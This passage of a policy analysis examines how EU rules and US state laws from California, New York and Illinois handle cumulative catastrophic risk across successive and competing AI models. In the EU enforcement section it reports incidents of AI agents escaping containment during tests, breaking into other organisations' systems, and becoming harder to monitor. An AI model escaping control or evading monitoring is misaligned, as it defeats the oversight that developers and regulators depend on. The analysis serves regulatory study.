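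An earlier model can serve as the reference if it has passed the full risk assessment, or if it came onto the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Models that qualify by date need no assessment under the Code. In either case, the signatory must also know enough about the model and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3 as an example of the advanced models then on the EU market. OpenAI might therefore be able to use o3 as the reference for a new model that was no more capable.

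The new model must meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks apart from a negligible margin of error, and there must be no known difference that could materially increase the risk. Signatories may disregard minor improvements in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

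Small increases could therefore pass one after another. Suppose a company compares each new model with the one before it, starting from model A, and treats any increase in risk below 5% as immaterial. If each model carries 2% more risk than the last, every model passes, but the risk is 22% higher than model A's after ten steps and 49% higher after twenty. If the company had to compare every new model with A, the third step would fail because the risk would be 6% higher.

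It is unclear whether the Code allows this. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment, and model B may have skipped the outside evaluation. The rules for a reference model that loses its status describe such omissions as exempted parts of the full assessment. This suggests that B never completed the full assessment and can't serve as the reference for C. But signatories must carry out the full assessment before any release, so a company could argue that B completed the version that applied to it. The purpose of the rules favours the stricter reading, under which B can't be a reference. The AI Office could settle this by accepting a newer model as a reference only if that model had itself undergone outside evaluation.

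The Code has other protections against a long chain of comparisons. A signatory must explain in the Model Report why a model qualifies, so the AI Office could trace the chain back to model A. A company that knew it was on the tenth step might also have good reason to believe that the risk had materially increased.

Delays could also add up if the AI Office or the company discovers that model A was not safe. The company then has six months to find another reference for B or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. If B turned out to be unsafe only at the end of that period, the company could get another six months for C, and then for D. The total delay should be much shorter if all four models have the same flaw, because the company would then have reason to doubt them all at once.

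The chain probably matters little for flagship models, which usually improve far too much to qualify. It matters more for the smaller models and frequent updates that appear between them. Even if the risk per model didn't increase, a company could release ten similarly safe models with no outside evaluation of any of them, and nobody would have to estimate their total risk.

### The security exemption for weaker models

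Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and tampering. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Samwald and colleagues give no reason for the exemption, but a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, which is also the argument for Google DeepMind's similar provision. Signatories must still assess an exempt model's risks, add safety measures and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

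Besides guarding against theft, Commitment 6 includes measures to prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems and to stop people from sabotaging its training. An exempt model could still cause harm in either case, and a better open-weight model would not prevent it.

The exemption is easier to check than the competitor clauses in company frameworks, because anyone can download the open-weight model and test it. But its baseline also changes as new models are released, and the open-weight model doesn't need to have passed a risk assessment, so one careless release by a company outside the Code could exempt many weaker models. It is also unclear whether a model that is weaker overall but better at, say, virology counts as "inferior". Signatories should probably have to show that their model is weaker in every area that matters for systemic risk, since a thief might want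 it for just one skill.

### What the AI Act allows

Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could disagree with a signatory that followed every step and found its model acceptable. The Act might also cover combined risks that the Code leaves out.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. The definition refers to models in the plural and does not require a single model to cause the whole risk. Article 55 obliges providers of these models to assess and mitigate possible "systemic risks at Union level". This phrase describes the scale of the risk without limiting how many models contribute to it, so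 a danger created by several models together could qualify.

The definition may still miss some cumulative risk. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the frontier advances, an older model may no longer fit this description, even though it is just as dangerous as before. On a strict reading, the risk from a growing number of older models might not count as systemic.

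In June 2026, the Commission appointed the members of a scientific panel of independent experts that can warn the AI Office about systemic risks. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Because the article refers to a single model, an alert about the combined risk from several models would be hard to fit into this procedure, although the panel could send alerts about several models at once. It does not appear to have issued any alerts by December 2026. The panel can also advise less formally. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members could propose topics for future work at their November meeting, which could include cumulative risk.

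The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

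Suppose five developers each have a model that carries a 0.3% chance per year of causing a catastrophic cyberattack in Europe, and suppose the Commission considers an annual risk of 0.5% acceptable for one model and 1% for all models combined. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 1.5%, which exceeds the 1% limit even though every model is within its own limit.

The Commission could probably collect the information needed to discover this. It can require providers to hand over documents and any other information necessary to show they comply with Article 55, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Signatories already have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, so asking for those estimates in a comparable form seems reasonable. If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the models itself.

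The Commission would find it harder to force total risk down. Under Article 93, it can request mitigation if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. A combined risk of 1.5% might justify such a concern. But each developer could reply that its own model was acceptable and that its legal duties could not depend on what four competitors had done. The Act sets no limit on total risk and has no rule for deciding which developer must reduce its share. A request for modest extra safeguards from all five developers might survive a court challenge, but recalling one of five equally risky models would be hard to defend.

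The Commission would be in a much stronger position if the models shared a flaw. If all five relied on a type of monitoring that attackers had learned to evade, each would be more dangerous than its developer had believed, and the Commission could require every developer to fix the problem without relying on the models' combined risk.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 29 August according to Mondaq). Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

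The Commission sharpened its language after reports that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Some argued that it covers only models already on the market, and these agents had escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the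 test environment and affected the EU market. The Code goes further, because its signatories have promised to stop developing a model if its risks are unacceptable.

The office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

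These questions are a step towards counting across models and companies. The scientific panel helped write them, and they cover every case in which a model breached containment. The answers could show whether escapes are becoming more common and whether they share the same causes. They would not directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, which might come from a kind of failure that has never happened.

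Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. He describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Without such checks, a total calculated from several Model Reports would include the errors in each, and it would be too low if every developer underestimated its risk.

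In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Such a case would be about how well each company had assessed its own models, and the Commission could win it without deciding how much risk the two companies had created together.

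## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. The EU Code, by contrast, allows its signatories to release a model only if they have found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge their reasoning. New York's legislature passed a risk acceptance standard in 2025, but the version of the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 leaves it out.

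Under an acceptance standard, a court can find that a developer took too much risk. If a law only requires developers to publish and follow their own rules, a court can find that a developer broke those rules, failed to report something or misled people. Such a law covers cumulative risk only if the state requires developers to report it or a developer promises to count it.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

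California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

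- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Legislators counted computing power cumulatively, so a developer must add any later fine-tuning to the original training run. They did not treat harm the same way. Suppose AI agents attack companies' computer systems without human oversight, and that the developers could have foreseen a material risk of this:

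| Invented case | Total damage | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| One attack by one developer's model | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 40 separate attacks by that model, each costing $50 million | $2 billion | Probably not |
| Three separate attacks by three developers' models, each costing $400 million | $1.2 billion | Probably not |
| One attack in which the three models work together | $1.2 billion | Yes, for each developer whose model contributes materially |

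The second case is uncertain because SB 53 does not define "incident". If the model launched all 40 attacks on the same morning through the same software flaw, a court might treat them as one incident. Forty attacks carried out over a year for different criminals would be much harder to count as one incident.

SB 53 handles the fourth case well, because a developer's model does not have to be the only cause of the disaster and the definition does not divide the damage among developers. Under Meta's old test, by contrast, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" the harm. But SB 53 might not cover a biological attack in which three models each explained a different step. If none of them gave expert-level help by itself, the attack might not meet the first condition, even though their combined help was at that level.

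The single-incident condition is sensible because it keeps the law focused on disasters. Without it, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might pass the billion-dollar threshold through many small thefts. But the condition also means that the definition leaves out a danger that grows through many medium-sized attacks.

The single-incident condition still allows probabilities to be combined across models. Suppose ten models each carry an independent 0.5% chance of causing a single billion-dollar attack. The chance of at least one such attack is about 4.9%, and each attack counted is a single incident. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to do this calculation. It also gives no figure for a "material" risk, so each developer might decide that 0.5% is too small to be material.

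The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that explains a dangerous technique, but not a rival's chatbot. This is a better baseline than a competitor's latest model because it doesn't rise with every release. It could still rise if people posted chatbots' answers on ordinary websites, which might then count as public sources.

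But the baseline only helps define the risk. SB 53 does not appear to prohibit a clause like OpenAI's, which lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's release. A developer could include such a clause in its published framework and comply with the law by following it.

### What developers report in California

Most of SB 53's safety duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Each must publish a framework describing its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection against theft, among other things. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

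That decision is risk acceptance, but the developer sets the criterion. A company could promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as OpenAI does, to reduce it to "moderate or lower", as Meta does, or to keep the combined risk from all its models below 1% a year. SB 53 permits all three and requires the company to comply with whatever it publishes.

A company that broke such a promise could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). But the company could also change the promise. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it doesn't require the state to agree. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, and a limit on total risk would be one of the hardest promises to keep.

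A developer must publish a report on each new model before or when it deploys the model to outside users. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The same requirements apply to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

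SB 53 leaves the developer to choose whether to compare each update with the one before it or with the last version it reported on. If the developer compares only with the one before, small increases in risk could build up without a new report.

SB 53 separately requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of "its frontier models", every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The plural "models" would allow a single assessment of them all, but a developer could also send a separate paragraph on each. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

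From 1 January 2027, the office must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, aggregated across developers. The report will cover only incidents that have already happened. Developers must generally report an incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The theft or escape of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape that hurt nobody might therefore go unreported, even if it revealed a flaw that several developers' models shared.

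A short list of incidents would also be weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance were 2% a year, there would be a 90% chance of five years without one, so the reports could look the same as they would if the chance were 0.1% a year. The quarterly summaries on internal use might contain better evidence, but SB 53 does not require the office to combine them or include them in its annual report.

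Each year, California's attorney general must also report on whistleblower disclosures, again in anonymised and aggregated form, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, including whether the single-incident condition still makes sense.

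### New York's lost acceptance standard

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally went much further. The version that passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required the developer to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk. This was a legal acceptance standard that the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce.

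Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after reaching a deal with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with rules modelled on California's:

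| | 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for deployment | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The developer's own framework |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
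| Could the attorney general seek a court order under the Act? | Yes | The Act provides only for civil penalties |

The final law no longer sets a standard for how much risk is acceptable, but it requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles thresholds, safeguards and deployment decisions. The legislature declared that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it did so in the findings that introduce the law, which do not create a duty.

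The amended law's only bar on deployment is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the state's costs. The statement must cover the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state may require further information. This requirement applies even to fairly safe models, and a company that meets it could still lawfully deploy a dangerous model that passes under the company's own framework.

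Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair. The 2025 bill did not define "unreasonable", so a developer couldn't know in advance whether a 0.1% chance of critical harm was too high. Courts apply reasonableness standards to many dangerous activities, but they usually have past accidents and established practice to guide them, and frontier AI has little of either. The legislature could have answered the objection with a more specific standard, such as a maximum probability or a list of required safeguards, but it chose to have no standard.

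Even the original bill would not have limited cumulative risk across models. A court would have considered whether deploying a particular model created an unreasonable risk. If a company's first nine models each carried a 0.1% risk and the court found this reasonable, a tenth with the same risk would probably have passed too, unless it interacted with the others. The bill did require developers to describe how they tested whether someone could combine a model with other software, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk.

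But the bill would have handled repeated harm from one model better than any of the three states' current laws. Its definition of critical harm did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it set no time limit. The 40 attacks in the earlier example, at $50 million each, would have totaled $2 billion, twice the bill's threshold. A developer that could foresee those attacks might have had to improve the model's safeguards or keep it off the market. Under the amended law, the same attacks would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

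The amendment also narrowed the meaning of deployment. In the 2025 bill, deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. In the amended law, it means only making the model available to others. Internal use now falls under a reporting duty like California's, with summaries due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule.

### What Illinois's auditors examine

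Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the single-incident condition. Its main addition is that each large developer must have an independent third party audit it every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as a duty "with no analog in California or New York law". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start a year later.

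The auditor examines the developer's conduct, not the safety of a particular model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires an audit of compliance with Section 10, which covers frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

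Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year under a framework that allows a 0.3% chance of catastrophe from each. If an auditor found that the company had run every test it promised, published all ten reports and followed its approval procedure for each release, the company would deserve a clean audit. It would also have accepted a total risk of about 3%, assuming the models' risks are independent, and the audit report would not have to mention that figure.

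The auditor also would not have to decide whether 0.3% was a sensible limit. The law calls for recommendations only on how the developer can improve its policies and processes for ensuring compliance. An auditor who thought the limit far too high could presumably say so, but setting that limit would not be a failure to comply.

The audit could still help with cumulative risk in two ways. If a developer promised in its framework to assess all its models together, as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the auditor would have to check that it had done so. The auditor may also need to examine the evidence behind a claim such as "the overall risk is very low", because Section 10 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer would not break this rule if its statement was wrong but reasonable and made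 in good faith.

Auditors would have good information for this work because they get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. An auditor who read ten model assessments in a row might well notice that all ten relied on the same filter, even if the developer had never assessed what would happen if the filter failed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

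Illinois also requires developers to publish their model-risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to collect them from different companies. But the law does not require a common scale, and verbal ratings such as "very low" and "moderate" can't be added together.

### California's verifiers and auditors

California added two laws on outside assessment in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, which may assess AI developers' products. The official digest of the final version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes these organisations as bodies that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for their expertise in assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in identifying suitable metrics and methods.

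A verifier's task is therefore closer to a risk assessment than to Illinois's compliance audit. The digest refers to the risks themselves, although CIO Dive describes the assessments as checks of compliance with state law. Each assessment still covers one system or model. If a system contains several models, a verifier could consider how they work together, but competing developers' separate products would not normally form one system.

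The scheme is also optional, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until the start of 2028 to set up the arrangements. Each verifier must send annual reports to the agency and the legislature, starting no earlier than a year after its designation. If the agency designated the first verifier on 1 January 2028, the first report might not arrive until 2029.

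An early draft of SB 813 came closer to an acceptance standard. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, provided each body had a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from whatever it certified. These bodies could have withdrawn certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

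That draft would have let private certifiers decide what risk was acceptable and given a legal benefit to developers that passed. Certifiers would still have issued certificates one at a time, so a certifier could have approved 20 models as individually acceptable, and each developer could have relied on its own certificate in court. The final digest mentions neither certification nor the presumption of reasonable care.

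CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, the companion law, creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These standards could make an assessment more trustworthy, but they do not limit how much risk a model may pose.

SB 813 could be more useful for cumulative risk through its working groups, which the agency must convene to help identify standards. One of them could propose a method for estimating the combined risk from several models. If the method became an industry-consensus best practice, SB 53 would require each large developer to describe its approach to incorporating it, though not to reduce its total risk.

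### The four questions in the states

None of the laws requires anyone to calculate a total, but they differ in what they judge and who receives the evidence:

| Law | What the law judges | Period | Baseline | Who receives evidence from several developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Each new or substantially modified model, and internal use of a developer's models | Yearly review of the framework; internal-use summaries usually every three months | Public sources other than AI models, for information only | Office of Emergency Services |
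| Amended RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 | As in SB 53, plus the developer's compliance | As in SB 53, plus a yearly audit | As in SB 53 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| SB 813 | An AI system or model | Yearly reports from verifiers | None in the digest | Government Operations Agency and legislature |
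| AB 1405 | Auditors' independence, transparency and integrity | No period for risk | No baseline for risk | The state keeps a registry of auditors |

The periods in the table determine when developers report. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not state how far ahead a developer should look when it estimates risk. One company could assess the next three months and another the next ten years, and both could report that a catastrophe was unlikely.

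These three laws cover older models better than the EU AI Act in one respect, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model even after much better ones appear. The EU Act's definition of systemic risk may exclude a model once the frontier has advanced. However, the state laws only require developers to publish a new report if they substantially modify the old model. California's Department of Technology could also recommend a narrower definition of "frontier model" in its annual review, because its task is to keep the term focused on models at the frontier.

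Any total would also leave out smaller companies. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its intended uses, but doesn't have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risks. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might need further legislation.

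New York has the most freedom to assess risk across the whole industry. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive quarterly risk assessments from large developers and may share them with other authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report with aggregated information about incidents and anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety. Illinois must publish a similar report from 2029. Either state could include an estimate of combined risk without a change in the law. California's law requires its emergency office to report only on incidents.

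The quarterly assessments cover internal use, however, so they would show New York only part of the risk. For publicly released models, the state would depend mainly on what developers publish. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and review companies' frameworks with DIGIT, which may help. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Each state would then have more than its own evidence to work with, but the reports would still need comparable estimates before anyone could add them up.

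### Federal law and the states' incident counts

Congress was already considering a block on state AI laws when New York passed its bill in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. A federal statute could override the state rules or replace them with stricter ones. When Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, in remarks quoted by the Daily Herald. Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had essentially created a national framework "even without federal action".

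By late November, New York had opened its registration portal and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York may let a developer report critical safety incidents under a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. Illinois would treat compliance with a suitable federal rule as compliance with its whole Act, but only if that rule also required equivalent independent audits.

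This would save developers from reporting the same incident several times, but it could make the states' annual counts less complete. New York requires developers that use the federal route to send it copies of their incident reports. California and Illinois do not, and the federal rule need not provide for sending reports to either state. If five large developers switched to federal reporting, New York would still receive their reports, but California's annual report might show fewer incidents only because those developers were reporting them to the federal government instead.

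## What the instruments leave out, and whether the omission is justified

The states' annual incident counts are the closest any of these instruments comes to a total across developers, but they cover only harm that has already happened. In the table below, "Adds up" means the instrument combines risks or incidents into a total. "Takes into account" means other models or later events can affect a decision, but nobody has to calculate a total. "Silent" means the instrument has no provision on the point.

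| Instrument | One developer's successive models | Other developers' models | Passing years | Who sees the total | What a rising total triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Takes into account; the August 2026 report adds up misalignment risk in principle | Takes into account | Takes into account: a report every three to six months | Staff and the public see ratings in words | No fixed response |
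| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Silent | Takes into account; may justify weaker safeguards | Takes into account: reviews safeguards that seem to be failing | Nobody; an internal group sees each part | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Silent | Took into account in version 3.0, for security against theft | Takes into account: tests throughout a model's life | Nobody | Nothing |
| Meta's framework | Silent | Took into account in the 2025 version | 2025 version covered only immediate or irremediable harm | Nobody | Nothing |
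| xAI's framework | Silent | No known provision | No known provision | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU Code | Takes into account: optional joint reports, yearly review of procedures | Takes into account: market analysis, interactions | Takes into account: six-monthly updates on the most capable models | Nobody yet; the AI Office could calculate it | Nothing specific |
| California's SB 53 | Takes into account: may assess internal use of all models together | Adds up past incidents | Takes into account: yearly review of the framework | Nobody | Nothing |
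| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Adds up past incidents | As in California | Nobody yet; the state could publish an estimate | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Adds up past incidents | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Nobody yet; the state could publish an estimate | Nothing |

The last column is almost empty. If a regulator calculated the total risk and found that it had doubled, none of these instruments would specify a response. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 was a small example, and it triggered no requirement in the company's policy. Developers' frameworks are much clearer about what should happen when a single model crosses a threshold.

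Instruments can "take into account" other developers' models in ways that have opposite effects. A comparison with rivals can allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards but require Anthropic to strengthen its own. A reference to other developers' models therefore does not show that an instrument limits cumulative risk.

Several instruments, including OpenAI's framework and SB 53, also exclude harm that builds up gradually. Meta's 2025 framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did the same by requiring a catastrophic outcome to be "instantaneous or irremediable".

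This omission could be large for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that cost by 1%, the extra $5 billion a year would be five times SB 53's damage threshold, but it would probably come from thousands of smaller crimes. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses totalling $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. The comparison with SB 53 is rough, because the $500 billion includes spending on defence and SB 53 counts only property damage.

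Most of the evidence also comes from developers. GovAI values Anthropic's Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they largely rely on self-reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found no established mechanism for validating developers' risk acceptance decisions before release. That has only partly changed since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules.

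### Adding risks within a model and across models

Risk managers already have methods for deciding whether a total risk is acceptable, but they usually apply to the total for a single system. The simplest method Ziosi and colleagues describe is a weighted sum that gives the most important hazards extra weight. More complicated methods allow for hazards that affect one another. Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", an operator may accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. For example, an AI developer might accept slightly more cyber risk in a model after reducing the model's biological risk.

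Ziosi and colleagues doubt that these methods will transfer easily to AI, because financial losses, deaths and violations of rights have no obvious common unit. They also do not settle whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Even a perfect answer to these questions would not give the cumulative risk. In the earlier example from the EU Code, a model that only just met a 0.3% limit in each of four areas carried a total risk of about 1.2%. Ten such models would carry a combined risk of about 11% if all the risks were independent. A developer could judge the 1.2% acceptable ten times without ever calculating the 11%.

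Ziosi and colleagues discuss accumulation across models elsewhere in their review, in the discussion of baselines. They use the phrase "boiling frog" for risk creep across the industry, and they list as an open problem how to define AI risk so that estimates stay comparable and reflect this build-up.

They classify it as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on the right approach but do not follow it. This seems optimistic, because it is far from obvious who should apply methods designed for one system to the products of several competing companies. They suggest that developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental bodies work on the problem. The list omits regulators, although the AI Office and the state agencies are the ones that receive evidence from several developers.

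Companies have a way to think about total risk when their own survival is at stake. Ziosi and colleagues mention "risk bearing capacity", which is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A company could be well within this capacity while the public bears far more risk than it would accept.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning about successive releases of open-weight models but does not propose a way to measure the total risk. Developers and legislators could still defend leaving it out on at least five grounds.

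### New models replace old ones

If a company withdraws its old model when it releases a new one, customers move to the new model and the two risks don't exist at the same time. Adding up the risks of every model the company has released, as though all were still in use, would overstate the danger.

Replacing old models stops the yearly risk from growing, but the risk still accumulates. Suppose a developer releases one model a year for five years, and each carries an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe for every year it is in use. The total risk over the five years is about 1.5% if all the models stay in use and about 0.5% if each replaces the last. Replacement therefore removes two-thirds of the risk in this example, but the remaining 0.5% is still five times the risk the developer accepted for one model in one year.

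The defence also relies on developers withdrawing their old models, so it fails for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and that the developer can't make users install later fixes. Attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so an old model could make a new one more dangerous.

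The same report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap persists, withdrawing a two-year-old closed model may take little away from an attacker, who could download an open-weight model with similar abilities.

Developers could make this defence much easier to check by publishing a withdrawal date for each model. Until that date, the model would count towards the total.

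### The estimates are too poor to add up

Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk are experts' guesses, and adding them together doesn't make them more accurate. If ten models each carry an independent risk of between 0.01% and 1%, their combined risk is between 0.1% and 9.6%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

This problem is more serious for some types of danger than for others. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate companies' thresholds into expected harm. They could build a rough model for cyberattacks, though many of its inputs were illustrative values they chose themselves. They found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons. It may therefore be feasible to estimate total cyber risk well before the total risk from all dangers.

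Some ways of guessing are also better than others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends questioning experts in a structured way, checking how well calibrated they are, and stating the uncertainty openly. It also acknowledges that existing attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how one event affects the probability of another. This supports the defence of the omission, because such links matter a great deal when adding up risks.

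But governments already use rough estimates to compare very different threats. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which places pandemics and cyberattacks on the same grid of likelihood and impact. AI developers could start with equally rough estimates. If a company defined "very low" as below 0.1% a year, then ten models with that rating would carry a total risk below 1% a year, however their risks were related. The company would have to define its terms, but it would not need new evidence about its models.

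An estimate of total risk is worth making even if it is too imprecise to justify blocking a release when the total rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. If a developer finds that it can't tell whether its ten models carry a total risk of 0.1% or 9.6%, it has learned how little it knew about the risk it was accepting when it approved them.

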